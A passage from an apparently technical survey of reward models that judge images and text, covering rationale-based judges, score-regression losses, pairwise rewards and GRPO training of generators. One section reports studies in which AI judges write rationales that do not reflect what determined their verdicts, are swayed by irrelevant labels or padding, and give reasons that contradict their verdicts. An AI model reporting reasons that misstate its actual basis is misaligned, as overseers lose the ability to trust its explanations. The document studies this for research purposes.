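Suppose the teacher always gives the same explanation for a certain pair of images. The student writes that explanation with probability 0.2 and, after writing it, chooses the right image with probability 0.9. The bound is then log 0.9 + log 0.2 = log 0.18. The student reaches the right answer through this explanation 18% of the time, and other explanations can only add to its total probability of choosing correctly. In general, the gap between the two sides of the formula is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution over explanations and the student's distribution given the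 preference.

The bound requires an explanation to predict the preference, but not to be true. The filter has the same weakness, because its prompt includes the request and the explanation with its scores, but not the images. If the teacher knows that people preferred image A and invents a distorted hand in image B, the explanation will pass, since anyone who reads it would choose A. The filter can catch vague explanations and those that favour the wrong image. Wang, Wei and colleagues say it also removes hallucinations, but it can do so only when the invented detail favours the wrong image.

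### From pairs to single scores

Training an image generator requires a score for each individual image. The team therefore had the teacher assess every image separately, using the filtered comparison as a hint that it was not allowed to mention. The teacher scored each aspect from 1 (major failures) to 4 (no noticeable flaws), with decimals. The student learned from both these assessments and the comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the plain average of the scores for the aspects that apply, so scores of 3.2, 2.6 and 3.5 give a reward of 3.1.

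The evidence lower bound doesn't cover this step, which assumes that the criteria for comparing two images also apply to scoring one. The team acknowledges that both images in a pair might get high scores although one is clearly worse, or that an image's score might depend on which other image the teacher had compared it with.

In the comparisons, the justification for each aspect comes before the scores, but in the prompts for single images, each score comes before its justification. A language model writes from left to right, so a justification cannot influence a score that precedes it, although it may influence the scores for later aspects. The scores used as rewards therefore come after less reasoning than the description of the method suggests.

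### What the explanations add

The team trained the same student on the same amount of data from the teacher's unaided judgments, to test whether the method does more than copy a larger model. The table gives the percentage of human preferences each model predicted correctly.

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4 | 50.1 |
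| Student after plain distillation | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| Teacher | 64.1 | 76.3 |

Plain distillation trails RationalRewards by 6.8 and 17.3 points, and RationalRewards overtakes its teacher on editing. The team attributes these gains to the structured explanations. But only the full method gave its teacher the human preferences, so the comparison with plain distillation combines the effect of the explanations with the effect of all 80,000 human labels. Training the same student on the labels without explanations would have separated the two effects.

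RationalRewards worked better as a training reward than both a scalar reward model and the 32-billion-parameter teacher used directly as a judge. The text-to-image results come from UniGenBench++, scored out of 100, and the editing results from ImgEdit-Bench, scored out of 5.

| Generator | Before training | Scalar reward | Teacher as judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (text to image) | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
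| SD-3.5-Medium (text to image) | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
| Qwen-Image (text to image) | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |
| Flux.1 Kontext (editing) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (editing) | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.38 |

The teacher also writes out its reasoning but had lower results, which suggests that training on preferences matters as well as reasoning. The gains were uneven, and SD-3.5-Medium became worse at rendering text, dropping from 15.2 before training to 10.1 after. The team also claims that requiring the judge to give reasons makes it resistant to reward hacking.

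The explanations can also be used without training the generator. The judge critiques an image and, if any aspect scores below 3.0, rewrites the user's request, and the generator tries once more. This way, Flux.1 Kontext scored 4.01 on ImgEdit-Bench and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 4.43, both higher than with reinforcement learning. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether these generators had already been trained with reinforcement learning. It presents prompt revision as an alternative to that training, but describes it as an addition when discussing these two scores.

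PICA-Bench, a test of physically realistic editing, gives a more informative comparison. Flux.1 Kontext's score rose from 41.1 to 45.3 with a tool that rewrites requests before any image exists, and to 48.1 with revisions based on the judge's critique. Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 49.7 to 51.0 with the rewriting tool and to 55.7 with the revisions. The critiques thus seem to contain useful information about the particular image, although revising also gave the models a second attempt.

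### Whether the rationale shows what determined the score

A useful critique can still misrepresent how the judge reached its score. A rationale is faithful if the factors it cites are the ones that produced the score. Explanations written after the fact are an obvious concern, because the teacher already had the verdict when it wrote them, and the student learns to imitate them. But the student has no verdict to start from when it judges a new pair. If it writes its reasons first, they can affect its verdict, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

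One way to investigate where a judge's written reasoning comes from is to change something that should not matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two paraphrases of the same summary. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. The judges saw the labels first swapped, then correct. When the judges gave a verdict with a brief explanation, correcting the labels changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts, though the summaries stayed the same. When misleading labels did not change the verdict, the explanations still changed, though the team measured this only by comparing the texts automatically.

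Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, as 76 to 82% of verdicts still changed. It also made the judges easier to sway with padding. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 9 to 14 percentage points for these judges, compared with 4 to 11 points for judges that gave only a brief explanation.

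A stricter procedure worked much better. The judges first wrote notes supported by passages from the texts, then had to base their scores on those notes without changing them. Only 5 to 22% of verdicts changed after the correction, and padding shifted verdicts by at most 2 points. Some of this stability comes from ties, which the judges declared for 82 to 94% of equivalent pairs when they saw no labels. The study covers only summaries and small models, and gives no confidence intervals.

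Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with people's. They split the annotators' explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points and measured what share of them appeared among a judge's five reasons. The best of 19 models matched only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. In one case, both correctly preferred a set of advertisements that kept to a limit of 100 characters. The o3 model pointed out that the other set broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the preferred set for its emojis and for a heading that described the advertisements as within the limit.

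Training that rewards only the verdict, as DeepSeek-GRM's and Libra's does, can make the reasons worse. In the same study, such training lowered a judge's match with human reasons from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking details takes more work but brings no extra reward if a superficial cue predicts the verdict equally well.

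Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found the same decline and linked it to the quality of the generators trained with these judges. They counted how often a judge reached the correct verdict but missed the main reason given in a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B missed it in 40.0% of its correct verdicts, and in 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. The figure was 59.0% for RRM-32B, from the *Reward Reasoning Models* project. RRM-32B and the original Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate (74.7% and 74.1%), but a generator trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge improved, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

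Among the judges that Lai and colleagues used in training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the generator's final performance (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The share of cases in which a judge got both the verdict and the reason right correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These correlations come from a handful of judges, most of them variants of two Qwen3 models.

Agreement with a reference also doesn't show that a judge's reasoning is faithful, since the judge can choose an answer for its length and then cite the right reason. Many of the references in *R-Align* are themselves explanations after the fact, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them with the correct label in view. The results do show that a judge's reasons provide information about its value as a reward beyond what its accuracy provides.

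Both teams therefore made the reward depend on the reasons too. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied two scores:

reward = match with human reasons × correctness of the verdict

The judge earns a reward only if its verdict is correct and at least one of its reasons matches a human's. Training with this reward raised the match with human reasons to 37%. It also raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments, to 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for verdict-only training. A generator trained with the new judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. *R-Align*'s version of the reward also produced better generators, which averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4.

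When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, its verdicts began to contradict them. A judge can therefore learn to write reasons that people would recognize without basing its verdict on them.

These rewards need reference explanations, which are scarce. Asking another model whether a rationale is correct would cost less than collecting them, but *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found this to be a poor check. Three judges rated models' explanations for denying requests, and gave 84 to 89% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. The ratings hardly distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One judge reached 0.97 when asked the more specific question of whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would reverse the decision. The researchers could tell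 that this judge was reliable only because they had an exact way to check its answers.

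## Training the judge to give accurate graded scores

A judge can reach the right verdict for the right reason and still give inaccurate scores. DeepSeek-GRM's training, for example, checked only which answer scored highest. GRPO updates the generator using the differences between scores, so the judge needs a different training objective, one that makes the scores themselves accurate.

### Why next-token training suits scores badly

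When a judge learns scores by ordinary next-token prediction, the loss is the cross-entropy −log p(s\*), where s\* is the reference score. This loss depends only on the probability of the right token. Suppose the right score is 5 and two judges each give it a probability of 0.4. The first puts the remaining 0.6 on a score of 4, the second on a score of 1. Both have a loss of 0.92, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 2.6, with squared errors of 0.36 and 5.76.

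This would not matter with unlimited data, because cross-entropy is lowest when the judge's probabilities match the true ones, and the mean score under those probabilities is then the best possible prediction. But a judge trained on limited data always makes some errors, and cross-entropy does nothing to keep them small.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Some developers still use that rule, for example in *RoboJudge* (2026), a judge for robot videos.

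### TRACT: a regression loss alongside the reasoning

An earlier method, regression-aware fine-tuning, replaced cross-entropy with the squared error of the expected score, but its judges did not reason. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combined the two. For an input x, written reasoning z and reference score s\*, their loss is

loss = λ · (ŝ − s\*)² − log p(z, s\* | x), where ŝ = Σ k · p(k | x, z)

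The first term, the squared error, pulls the expected score ŝ towards the reference score. The second is ordinary next-token prediction with cross-entropy, which teaches the judge to write the reasoning and the score. The weight λ is normally 1. Both terms have to stay in the loss throughout training. When the team trained with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, the judges began to write rambling assessments that often never reached a score.

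The training data are about 100,000 answers with scores from 1 to 5 and written reasoning, all from GPT-4. Training has two stages.

1. The judge learns from GPT-4's reasoning and scores.
2. This judge writes its own reasoning for every training example. The team discards the scores it gives, attaches the original scores to the new reasoning, and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the result.

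The second stage closes the gap between the judge's accuracy when it reads GPT-4's reasoning and when it writes its own, as it has to do in use. After stage 1, its typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 with its own. After stage 2, the error was 0.45 points in both cases.

The table shows the Pearson correlation between Mistral-7B's scores and the reference scores, averaged over four test sets. A correlation of 1 means the judge's scores rise with the reference scores in a perfect straight line, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

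| Loss | Reasoning in the training data | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Parsed | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Parsed | 0.557 |
| Squared error | None | Expected | 0.623 |
| Both | GPT-4's | Expected | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | Judge's own | Parsed | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Judge's own | Expected | 0.617 |
| Both (TRACT) | Judge's own | Expected | 0.650 |

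Much of TRACT's improvement comes from reading out the expected score. For a judge trained with cross-entropy on its own reasoning, this raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617, and adding the squared-error loss raised it by another 0.033. Among judges trained with the squared-error loss, reasoning helped only when they were trained on reasoning they had written themselves. A judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning did worse than one that wrote no reasoning (0.556 against 0.623). Sampling several rationales and averaging their expected scores did not improve TRACT.

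### REAL: the same idea in reinforcement learning

TRACT treats every rationale that the judge wrote in stage 1 as a good example. Reinforcement learning can instead favour the rationales that lead to accurate scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, give each rationale z the reward

r(z) = −(ŝ(z) − s\*)² + λ · log p(s\* | x, z)

This reward is unusual because it depends on the judge's own probabilities, which change as the judge learns. The quantity to maximize is the average reward, Σ π(z | x) · r(z) over all rationales, where π(z | x) is the probability that the judge writes z. Both factors depend on the judge's weights, so by the product rule the gradient has two terms:

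gradient = E[r(z) · ∇log π(z | x)] + E[∇r(z)]

The first term makes rationales with high rewards more likely, as in any reinforcement learning of this kind. The second corrects the final score directly. Its main part is −2(ŝ − s\*) · ∇ŝ, so if the judge's expected score is 4.4 and the right score is 5, the update raises the expected score. In GRPO, the score is one more sampled token, so the judge can only find a better score by chance.

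If the right score is 5 and two rationales lead to expected scores of 4.99 and 4.70, the parsed score is 5 in both cases, so any reward based on the parsed score is the same. The squared errors of the expected scores are 0.0001 and 0.09, so REAL can give the first rationale a higher reward. This distinction matters most when the judge is already fairly good and most of its parsed scores are right.

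The table gives average correlations on the same four test sets, from Zhang and colleagues' own runs. All four rows use expected scores.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACT's loss on GPT-4's reasoning | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT, both stages | 0.632 | 0.631 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | 0.641 | 0.632 | – |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

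The TRACT judge in REAL's comparison scores slightly lower than the 0.650 reported in the original TRACT paper, so part of REAL's lead could come from the set-up. REAL's gains are all on the three test sets that differ from the training data. On the fourth, which comes from the same source as the training data, REAL scored slightly lower than TRACT (0.932 against 0.939 for Mistral).

Most of the improvement appears to come from the new reward, judging by Zhang and colleagues' own tests, although they credit its combination with the two-term gradient. A reward based on the squared error of the parsed score gave 0.634, hardly better than TRACT. A reward based on the expected score gave 0.673 without the second gradient term. Adding that term at a weight of 0.01 raised the result to 0.679, but using its full theoretical weight lowered it to 0.667.

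A high correlation does not show that the scores are on the right scale, because subtracting one point from every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The paper proves that the prediction with the lowest squared error also has the highest possible correlation, but the reverse is not true. The average absolute error is therefore also worth checking. For Mistral, it fell from 0.81 points with TRACT to 0.70 with REAL.

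### Rewards for nearness to human scores

Many teams keep standard GRPO and only change how the reward falls with the judge's error. Lu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *OmniQuality-R*, trained an image judge, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, on photographs and generated images that people had scored. An earlier image judge, Q-Insight, earned 1 if its score was within a fixed margin of the human score and 0 otherwise. OmniQuality-R uses a Gaussian function instead:

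R = exp(−(ŝ − s\*)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 0.8

Here ŝ is the judge's predicted score. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) describes a video judge whose reward falls linearly with the error of its expected score. Another option is the squared error, which Liu, Yu and colleagues also used for their reasoning judges. The table compares these rewards on a five-point scale when the human score is 5.

| Judge's score | Exact match | Straight line | Gaussian, σ = 0.8 | Negative squared error |
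|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.46 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −16 |

The Gaussian reward is most sensitive to differences in error when scores are about 0.8 points off. Beyond two points it is almost flat, so it barely distinguishes large errors from very large ones, whereas squared error gives the largest errors the most weight. A flat reward also causes a problem in GRPO, which would magnify tiny differences when it divides by the standard deviation. In the second half of training, Lu and colleagues dropped every group whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0.001 or less. This removes groups whose scores are all nearly perfect, but also groups whose scores are all off by three points or more.

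Replacing the pass-or-fail reward with the Gaussian reward raised the correlation with human scores from 0.737 to 0.763 for the beauty of photographs, from 0.689 to 0.764 for how well a generated image matches its prompt, and from 0.911 to 0.937 for technical quality. REAL's judges gained nothing from a distance reward on parsed scores, probably because they wrote a single digit that was often exactly right. Human scores for images are usually averages such as 3.7, so an image judge is nearly always off by some amount, and the reward can vary with the size of the error.

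Lu and colleagues also used the judge to choose among 20 images per prompt from a small generator. The generator's score on GenEval, a test of counting, colours and positions, rose from 0.62 with a single image to 0.78 when the judge chose the image. They did not train a generator with the judge's scores.

### Why a Bradley-Terry reward drives scores to the extremes

Comparisons are easier to collect than scores, so developers would like to improve a pointwise judge with pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward looks like the natural way to do it. Let the judge score each image separately, giving s₊ to the image that people preferred and s₋ to the one they rejected, and let the reward be the probability that these scores imply for the human choice:

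M = σ((s₊ − s₋ − m) / τ)

Here m is a margin and τ sets how steeply the probability rises. The slopes of the reward are

∂M/∂s₊ = M(1 − M)/τ and ∂M/∂s₋ = −M(1 − M)/τ

M lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the first slope is always positive and the second always negative. The reward therefore grows whenever the judge raises s₊ or lowers s₋, whatever the current scores are. The margin shifts the curve but doesn't set a gap beyond which the reward stops growing.

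This is mostly harmless in a scalar reward model, whose scores are unbounded and meaningful only relative to each other. On a scale from 0 to 10, however, the reward is highest when the preferred image gets 10 and the rejected one gets 0, even if both are good and people only slightly preferred the first. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, observed scores drifting toward these extremes during training and call this score polarization. If an image wins some comparisons and loses others, training would push its score both up and down, and the score could settle in between, but many images appear in only one pair.

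With GRPO, updates also stay about as strong when the gap grows. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training they weaken because the slope shrinks. With m = 0 and τ = 1, the slope is 0.20 at a gap of one point and 0.007 at a gap of five. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks too and roughly cancels the effect.

Polarized scores can still rank pairs correctly, but they make poor graded rewards. If most of a generator's outputs score close to 10, GRPO has few real differences to learn from. The scores also can't be compared meaningfully across prompts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that rewards should therefore be calibrated, so that about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 are correct, whatever the prompt.

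### PD-GRPO: a reward that stops at a margin

Bai and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry reward with a method called Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization, or PD-GRPO. The judge evaluates each image of a pair N times without seeing the other image. Let μ₊ be the average score of the preferred image and μ₋ that of the rejected one. An evaluation with score s then earns

- 1 if it concerns the preferred image and s − μ₋ > m, otherwise 0;
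- 1 if it concerns the rejected image and μ₊ − s > m, otherwise 0.

The algorithm pools all 2N rewards and computes advantages as usual. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the margin is 0.05 and N is 4.

| Image | Scores | Average | Score needed | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.70, 0.74, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.75 | Above 0.77 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Rejected | 0.64, 0.68, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.72 | Below 0.70 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

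Three of the eight evaluations earn a reward and each get an advantage of 1.29, while the other five each get −0.77. The judge becomes more likely to reason as it did in the three that earned a reward.

Suppose that later in training the scores are 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 for the preferred image and 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 for the rejected one. Every evaluation now clears the margin, so all rewards are 1, all advantages are 0, and the pair no longer affects training. Bradley-Terry rewards would range only from 0.5225 to 0.5275, but dividing by their standard deviation would give the evaluations that scored 0.81 and 0.69 an advantage of 1.41 each, so training would keep pushing the scores apart.

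PD-GRPO does not teach the judge where on the scale a pair of images belongs, because scores of 0.3 and 0.2 earn the same reward as 0.8 and 0.7. The judge has to learn the absolute level from the earlier fine-tuning on scores, with a KL penalty to keep it close to that fine-tuned model. The method also requires the same minimum gap between the two scores whether one image is slightly or much worse, unless the developer sets a margin for each pair.

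### The Thinking Reward Model

Bai and colleagues trained their judge, the Thinking Reward Model, this way. It is based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The model first writes a checklist for each request and image, typically with 8 to 14 points for a generated image. It then answers each point with yes or no, summarizes the answers under three headings, and ends with a score from 0 to 10.

The fine-tuning data cover about 20,000 generated and 28,000 edited images. A teacher model wrote the checklists, answers and scores, while human experts refined its instructions, reviewed the checklists and calibrated the results. Scores from a single teacher barely distinguished generated images of similar quality, so the team added other models to spread the scores out. PD-GRPO then used about 4,000 preference pairs, with eight evaluations per image. The margin was 0.05 for generated images, where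 many pairs are close, and 0 for edits.

The table gives the percentage of human preferences that the judge predicted. For generated images, the main results leave out ties, and the stricter results count a tie as half right.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, no ties | GenAI-Bench, ties half right | Multimodal RewardBench 2, no ties | Multimodal RewardBench 2, ties half right | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing |
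|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 53.5 | 30.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 70.1 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 53.0 |
| After PD-GRPO | 71.2 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 63.9 | 58.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning. PD-GRPO added only about one point for generated images when ties are counted, though it added more for editing. Training as a whole also reduced ties from 56.6% to 20.7% of pairs on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The paper compares PD-GRPO with the Bradley-Terry reward only by the distribution of scores, so it's unclear how much polarization would have reduced accuracy or worsened a generator's results.

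Using the judge as the reward improved all three text-to-image generators that the team trained. TIIF, used here with long prompts, tests how well an image follows its prompt.

| Generator | GenEval before | GenEval after | TIIF before | TIIF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 | 0.89 | 75.62 | 81.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.73 | 74.82 | 81.38 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 0.66 | 0.72 | 72.81 | 76.15 |

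Five image editors also improved. On ImgEdit-Bench, BAGEL rose from 3.37 to 3.91 out of 5 and SenseNova-U1.5 from 4.30 to 4.52. SenseNova-U1.5 reached 4.51 when trained in the same set-up with EditScore, a 72-billion-parameter judge. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 15% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50% with EditScore. A wider spread gives GRPO larger score differences to learn from, although some of these differences may be noise.

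Flux.1 Kontext gained 0.14 points on the same benchmark when trained with the Thinking Reward Model, compared with 0.32 when Wang, Wei and colleagues trained it with RationalRewards. The two projects started from different baseline scores and used different settings, so this doesn't show which judge is the better reward. The Thinking Reward Model predicts human preferences between generated images more accurately than RationalRewards, but that did not guarantee a larger gain when training an image editor.

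### Rewarding the right gap

If the data show how much better one output is, the judge can learn the size of the gap as well as which output is better. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a text judge that scores two answers for helpfulness and then ranks them. The judge earns 4 points for the right ranking and loses more points the further its scores are from the reference values. The penalty is a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few extreme errors do not dominate. In 78% of groups, all the sampled judgments chose the same answer, so a reward for the ranking alone would have given the judge nothing to learn from. The distance penalty still separates better judgments from worse in those groups.

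*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Z-Image team, bases its whole training method on such distances. The team first trains a large teacher model that reasons, then a small student model that reproduces the teacher's scores without reasoning.

### Z-Reward: half-point human scores

Annotators score each generated image for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A guide describes five levels for each aspect, with 15 to 20 example images per level. Annotators then compare images for the same prompt that received the same level, and adjust scores up or down by half a point when they can tell the images apart. The final scale therefore has nine possible scores, from 1.0 to 5.0. Other staff check the results, and the team uses only the work of annotators who are accurate enough.

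A judge cannot consult the same material, because the example images alone would take up about 307,000 tokens. When scoring, the judge sees one image at a time, with nothing to compare it to, so it has to learn the scale during training.

### The teacher

The teacher is a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters. It writes its reasoning and then gives a probability for each score, from which the team computes the expected score μ. Each training example consists of two images for the same prompt, with human scores s\*₁ and s\*₂. The teacher assesses each image several times, and each assessment earns a weighted sum of two rewards. On this scale, which is four points wide, they are

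score reward = 1 − |μ₁ − s\*₁| / 4

gap reward = 1 − average of |(μ₁ − μ₂) − (s\*₁ − s\*₂)| / 4

The average covers all assessments of the other image. Suppose people gave the images 4.5 and 4.0, and the teacher's expected scores are 4.8 and 3.2. The score rewards are 0.925 and 0.8. The teacher's gap is 1.6 points and the human gap is 0.5, so the gap reward is 1 − 1.1/4 = 0.725. A Bradley-Terry reward would be higher for a gap of 1.6 than for the correct gap of 0.5. The gap reward is highest when the teacher's gap is exactly 0.5, so it cannot cause polarization.

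GRPO trains the judge on these rewards, while two ordinary losses adjust the score probabilities directly, much as the second term of REAL's gradient does. One loss penalizes errors in the gap, and the other is cross-entropy on the human score. Cross-entropy works poorly for scores on its own, but it helps alongside a distance-based objective because it depends on how widely the probabilities are spread, which the expected score doesn't reflect. Adding the log-probability of the right score also helped in REAL, raising the correlation from 0.660 to 0.679.

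### The student

The student, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, sees only the prompt, the image and the aspect to score. It learns to minimize

KL(q_teacher(s | x, z) ‖ q_student(s | x))

where q is the probability of each score s and z is the reasoning that the teacher wrote. The student never sees z. It gives its score in a single output token, whereas a reasoning judge of the same size writes about 750.

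The student has an advantage over its teacher because it learns the average of the teacher's score distributions across rationales during training. It learns this average because the single distribution that minimizes the average KL divergence from many others is their mean. Each rationale narrows the teacher's score distribution, so a reasoning judge can only approximate the average by sampling repeatedly.

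The table gives the percentage of human preferences that each judge predicted on a test set from the same annotation project.

| Training | Writes reasoning? | 27 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Next-token prediction of scores | No | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| GRPO on expected scores | Yes | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Teacher's method | Yes | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Imitating the teacher's reasoning | Yes | – | 83.1 |
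| Imitating the teacher's score distribution | No | – | 88.6 |

The small model thus did better by copying the teacher's scores than by learning to reason. Its scores also correlated with human scores almost as well as the teacher's did (0.739 compared with 0.762). When the human scores differed by more than half a point, the teacher was right in 98.9% of cases and the student in 98.0%, so nearly all their errors occurred when the human scores were closer. Expected scores again worked better in training than parsed ones. All these results are based on the team's own annotation rules, which were also used to train the trained judges.

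Because the student's score is a smooth function of the image, Jin and colleagues could pass its gradient straight back into a text-to-image generator instead of using GRPO. Professional annotators then compared the generator's images from before and after this training for 400 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The share of prompts on which they judged the new image better was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they judged it worse. This human comparison is stronger evidence than a rise in the judge's own score. But the baseline had not been trained with any reward model, so the comparison does not show that Z-Reward is a better reward than the alternatives.

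### Whether the score still depends on the reasoning

Training the score directly can make it depend less on the reasoning before it. Jin and colleagues report that their teacher's score sometimes seems to reflect the direct losses more than the reasoning, though only in a minority of cases. TRACT carries the same risk because its second stage trains the judge to give the reference score after reasoning that may have led it to a different score. The judge therefore learns to correct for its own reasoning.

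Li and Nishida (2026), in *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, measured how well the written reasoning of judges of technical image quality accounts for their scores. They had a version of Q-Insight write its assessment, then predict the score again from the text alone. Its average correlation with human scores on six datasets fell from 0.801 with the image to 0.737 without it. Most of the information was in the text, but the judge also used something from the image that it had not written down. Training it to reason first and then score from the text alone did not help (0.735). Rewarding accurate scores both with the image and from the text alone raised the text-only correlation to 0.783 without lowering the correlation with the image. Deleting words such as "good" and "poor" from the text hardly changed the result, so the text-only scores did not simply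 rely on a verdict contained in those words.

### What each method needs in labels

| Method | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TRACT | About 100,000 scores with reasoning | GPT-4 |
| REAL | The same scores, with reasoning only for the starting model | GPT-4 |
| OmniQuality-R | 27,000 scores for reinforcement learning | People, from existing datasets |
| Thinking Reward Model | About 48,000 scores with checklists, and 4,000 pairs | Models, with expert calibration; pairs partly from public preference data |
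| Z-Reward, teacher | Half-point scores on four aspects | Trained annotators |
| Z-Reward, student | None of its own | The teacher |

PD-GRPO requires the least work from people, who only have to order the two items in each pair, but it depends on a judge that already has a sensible scale. Z-Reward requires the most because its gap reward works only if half a point means the same to every annotator, so the team needs the guide, the comparisons and the checks. Jin and colleagues do not report how many images their annotators scored, so the total amount of annotation work is unknown. Once the teacher is trained, though, the student can learn from any number of images that no person has scored.

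TRACT and REAL need no human scores for training, but their judges learn GPT-4's scale, including any errors GPT-4 makes. The reference scores in their test sets also come partly from GPT-4. On the test set from the same source as the training data, a correlation above 0.9 shows that a small judge can reproduce GPT-4's scores, but not whether people would agree with them.

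## Using the scores to train a generator

Accurate scores from a judge are not enough for good training, because the training algorithm determines how those scores affect the generator and can erase or magnify the differences in score between outputs.

### One training step for a language model

Before training starts, the developer freezes the judge, so that only the generator's weights change. One step of GRPO then goes as follows.

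1. The generator answers a batch of prompts several times each. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, used 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, or 1,024 answers per step.
2. A program inserts each prompt and answer into the judge's instructions. If the generator reasons before answering, the program may remove that reasoning first, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues did in their work on RRC.
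3. The judge writes its assessments, and the program extracts a score from each one.
4. The program adds any other rewards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave a point to answers in the required format.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages within each group of answers to the same prompt, and adjusts the generator's weights accordingly.

After each update, the generator writes new answers for the judge to score. The generator never receives the judge's written assessment, which affects it only through a single score for the whole answer. If a story has a strong opening and a weak ending, every token still gets the same advantage.

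A graded score can also supplement a pass-or-fail check. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a model to write plans that a second, frozen model follows to solve mathematics and coding problems. The reward for a plan is

reward = 0.5 · (1 if the solution is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · quality · uplift

Here quality is a score between 0 and 1 from a reward model that writes no reasoning, and uplift is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate. Suppose two plans lead to correct solutions and have the same uplift of 0.5, but their quality scores are 0.9 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.725 and 0.65, whereas a reward based on correctness alone would be the same for both. With the combined reward, the two Qwen2.5-7B models together solved 54.9% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% when the reward was correctness alone.

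### What changes for image generators

Many image generators use flow matching. They start from random noise, and at each moment a network predicts a velocity v, the direction in which the picture x should change. With small steps of size h, from time t = 1 down to t = 0, the noise becomes an image:

next x = x − h · v

In this procedure, all the randomness comes from the starting noise, as *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out. A developer can still vary that noise to produce a group of different images for a judge to score. But GRPO's update also uses the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one, and a deterministic step provides no usable ratio because it has only one possible outcome.

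*Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding fresh noise at every step:

next x = x − h · v − h · σ²/(2t) · ε̂ + σ√h · ε

Here ε is the fresh noise, σ sets its strength, and ε̂ = x + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the starting noise. The term with ε̂ removes some old noise to compensate for the new. In theory, the images at each time t have the same overall distribution as without the fresh noise, so the added randomness does not itself lower their quality.

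Each step now draws from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the generator's weights. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the step's probability density is

−‖next x − centre‖² / (2σ²h)

GRPO can therefore treat each denoising step as it treats a token. All the steps that led to an image share its advantage. The update moves the centres towards the steps the generator took if the advantage is positive, and away from them if it is negative. Flow-GRPO also saves time by using fewer denoising steps during training.

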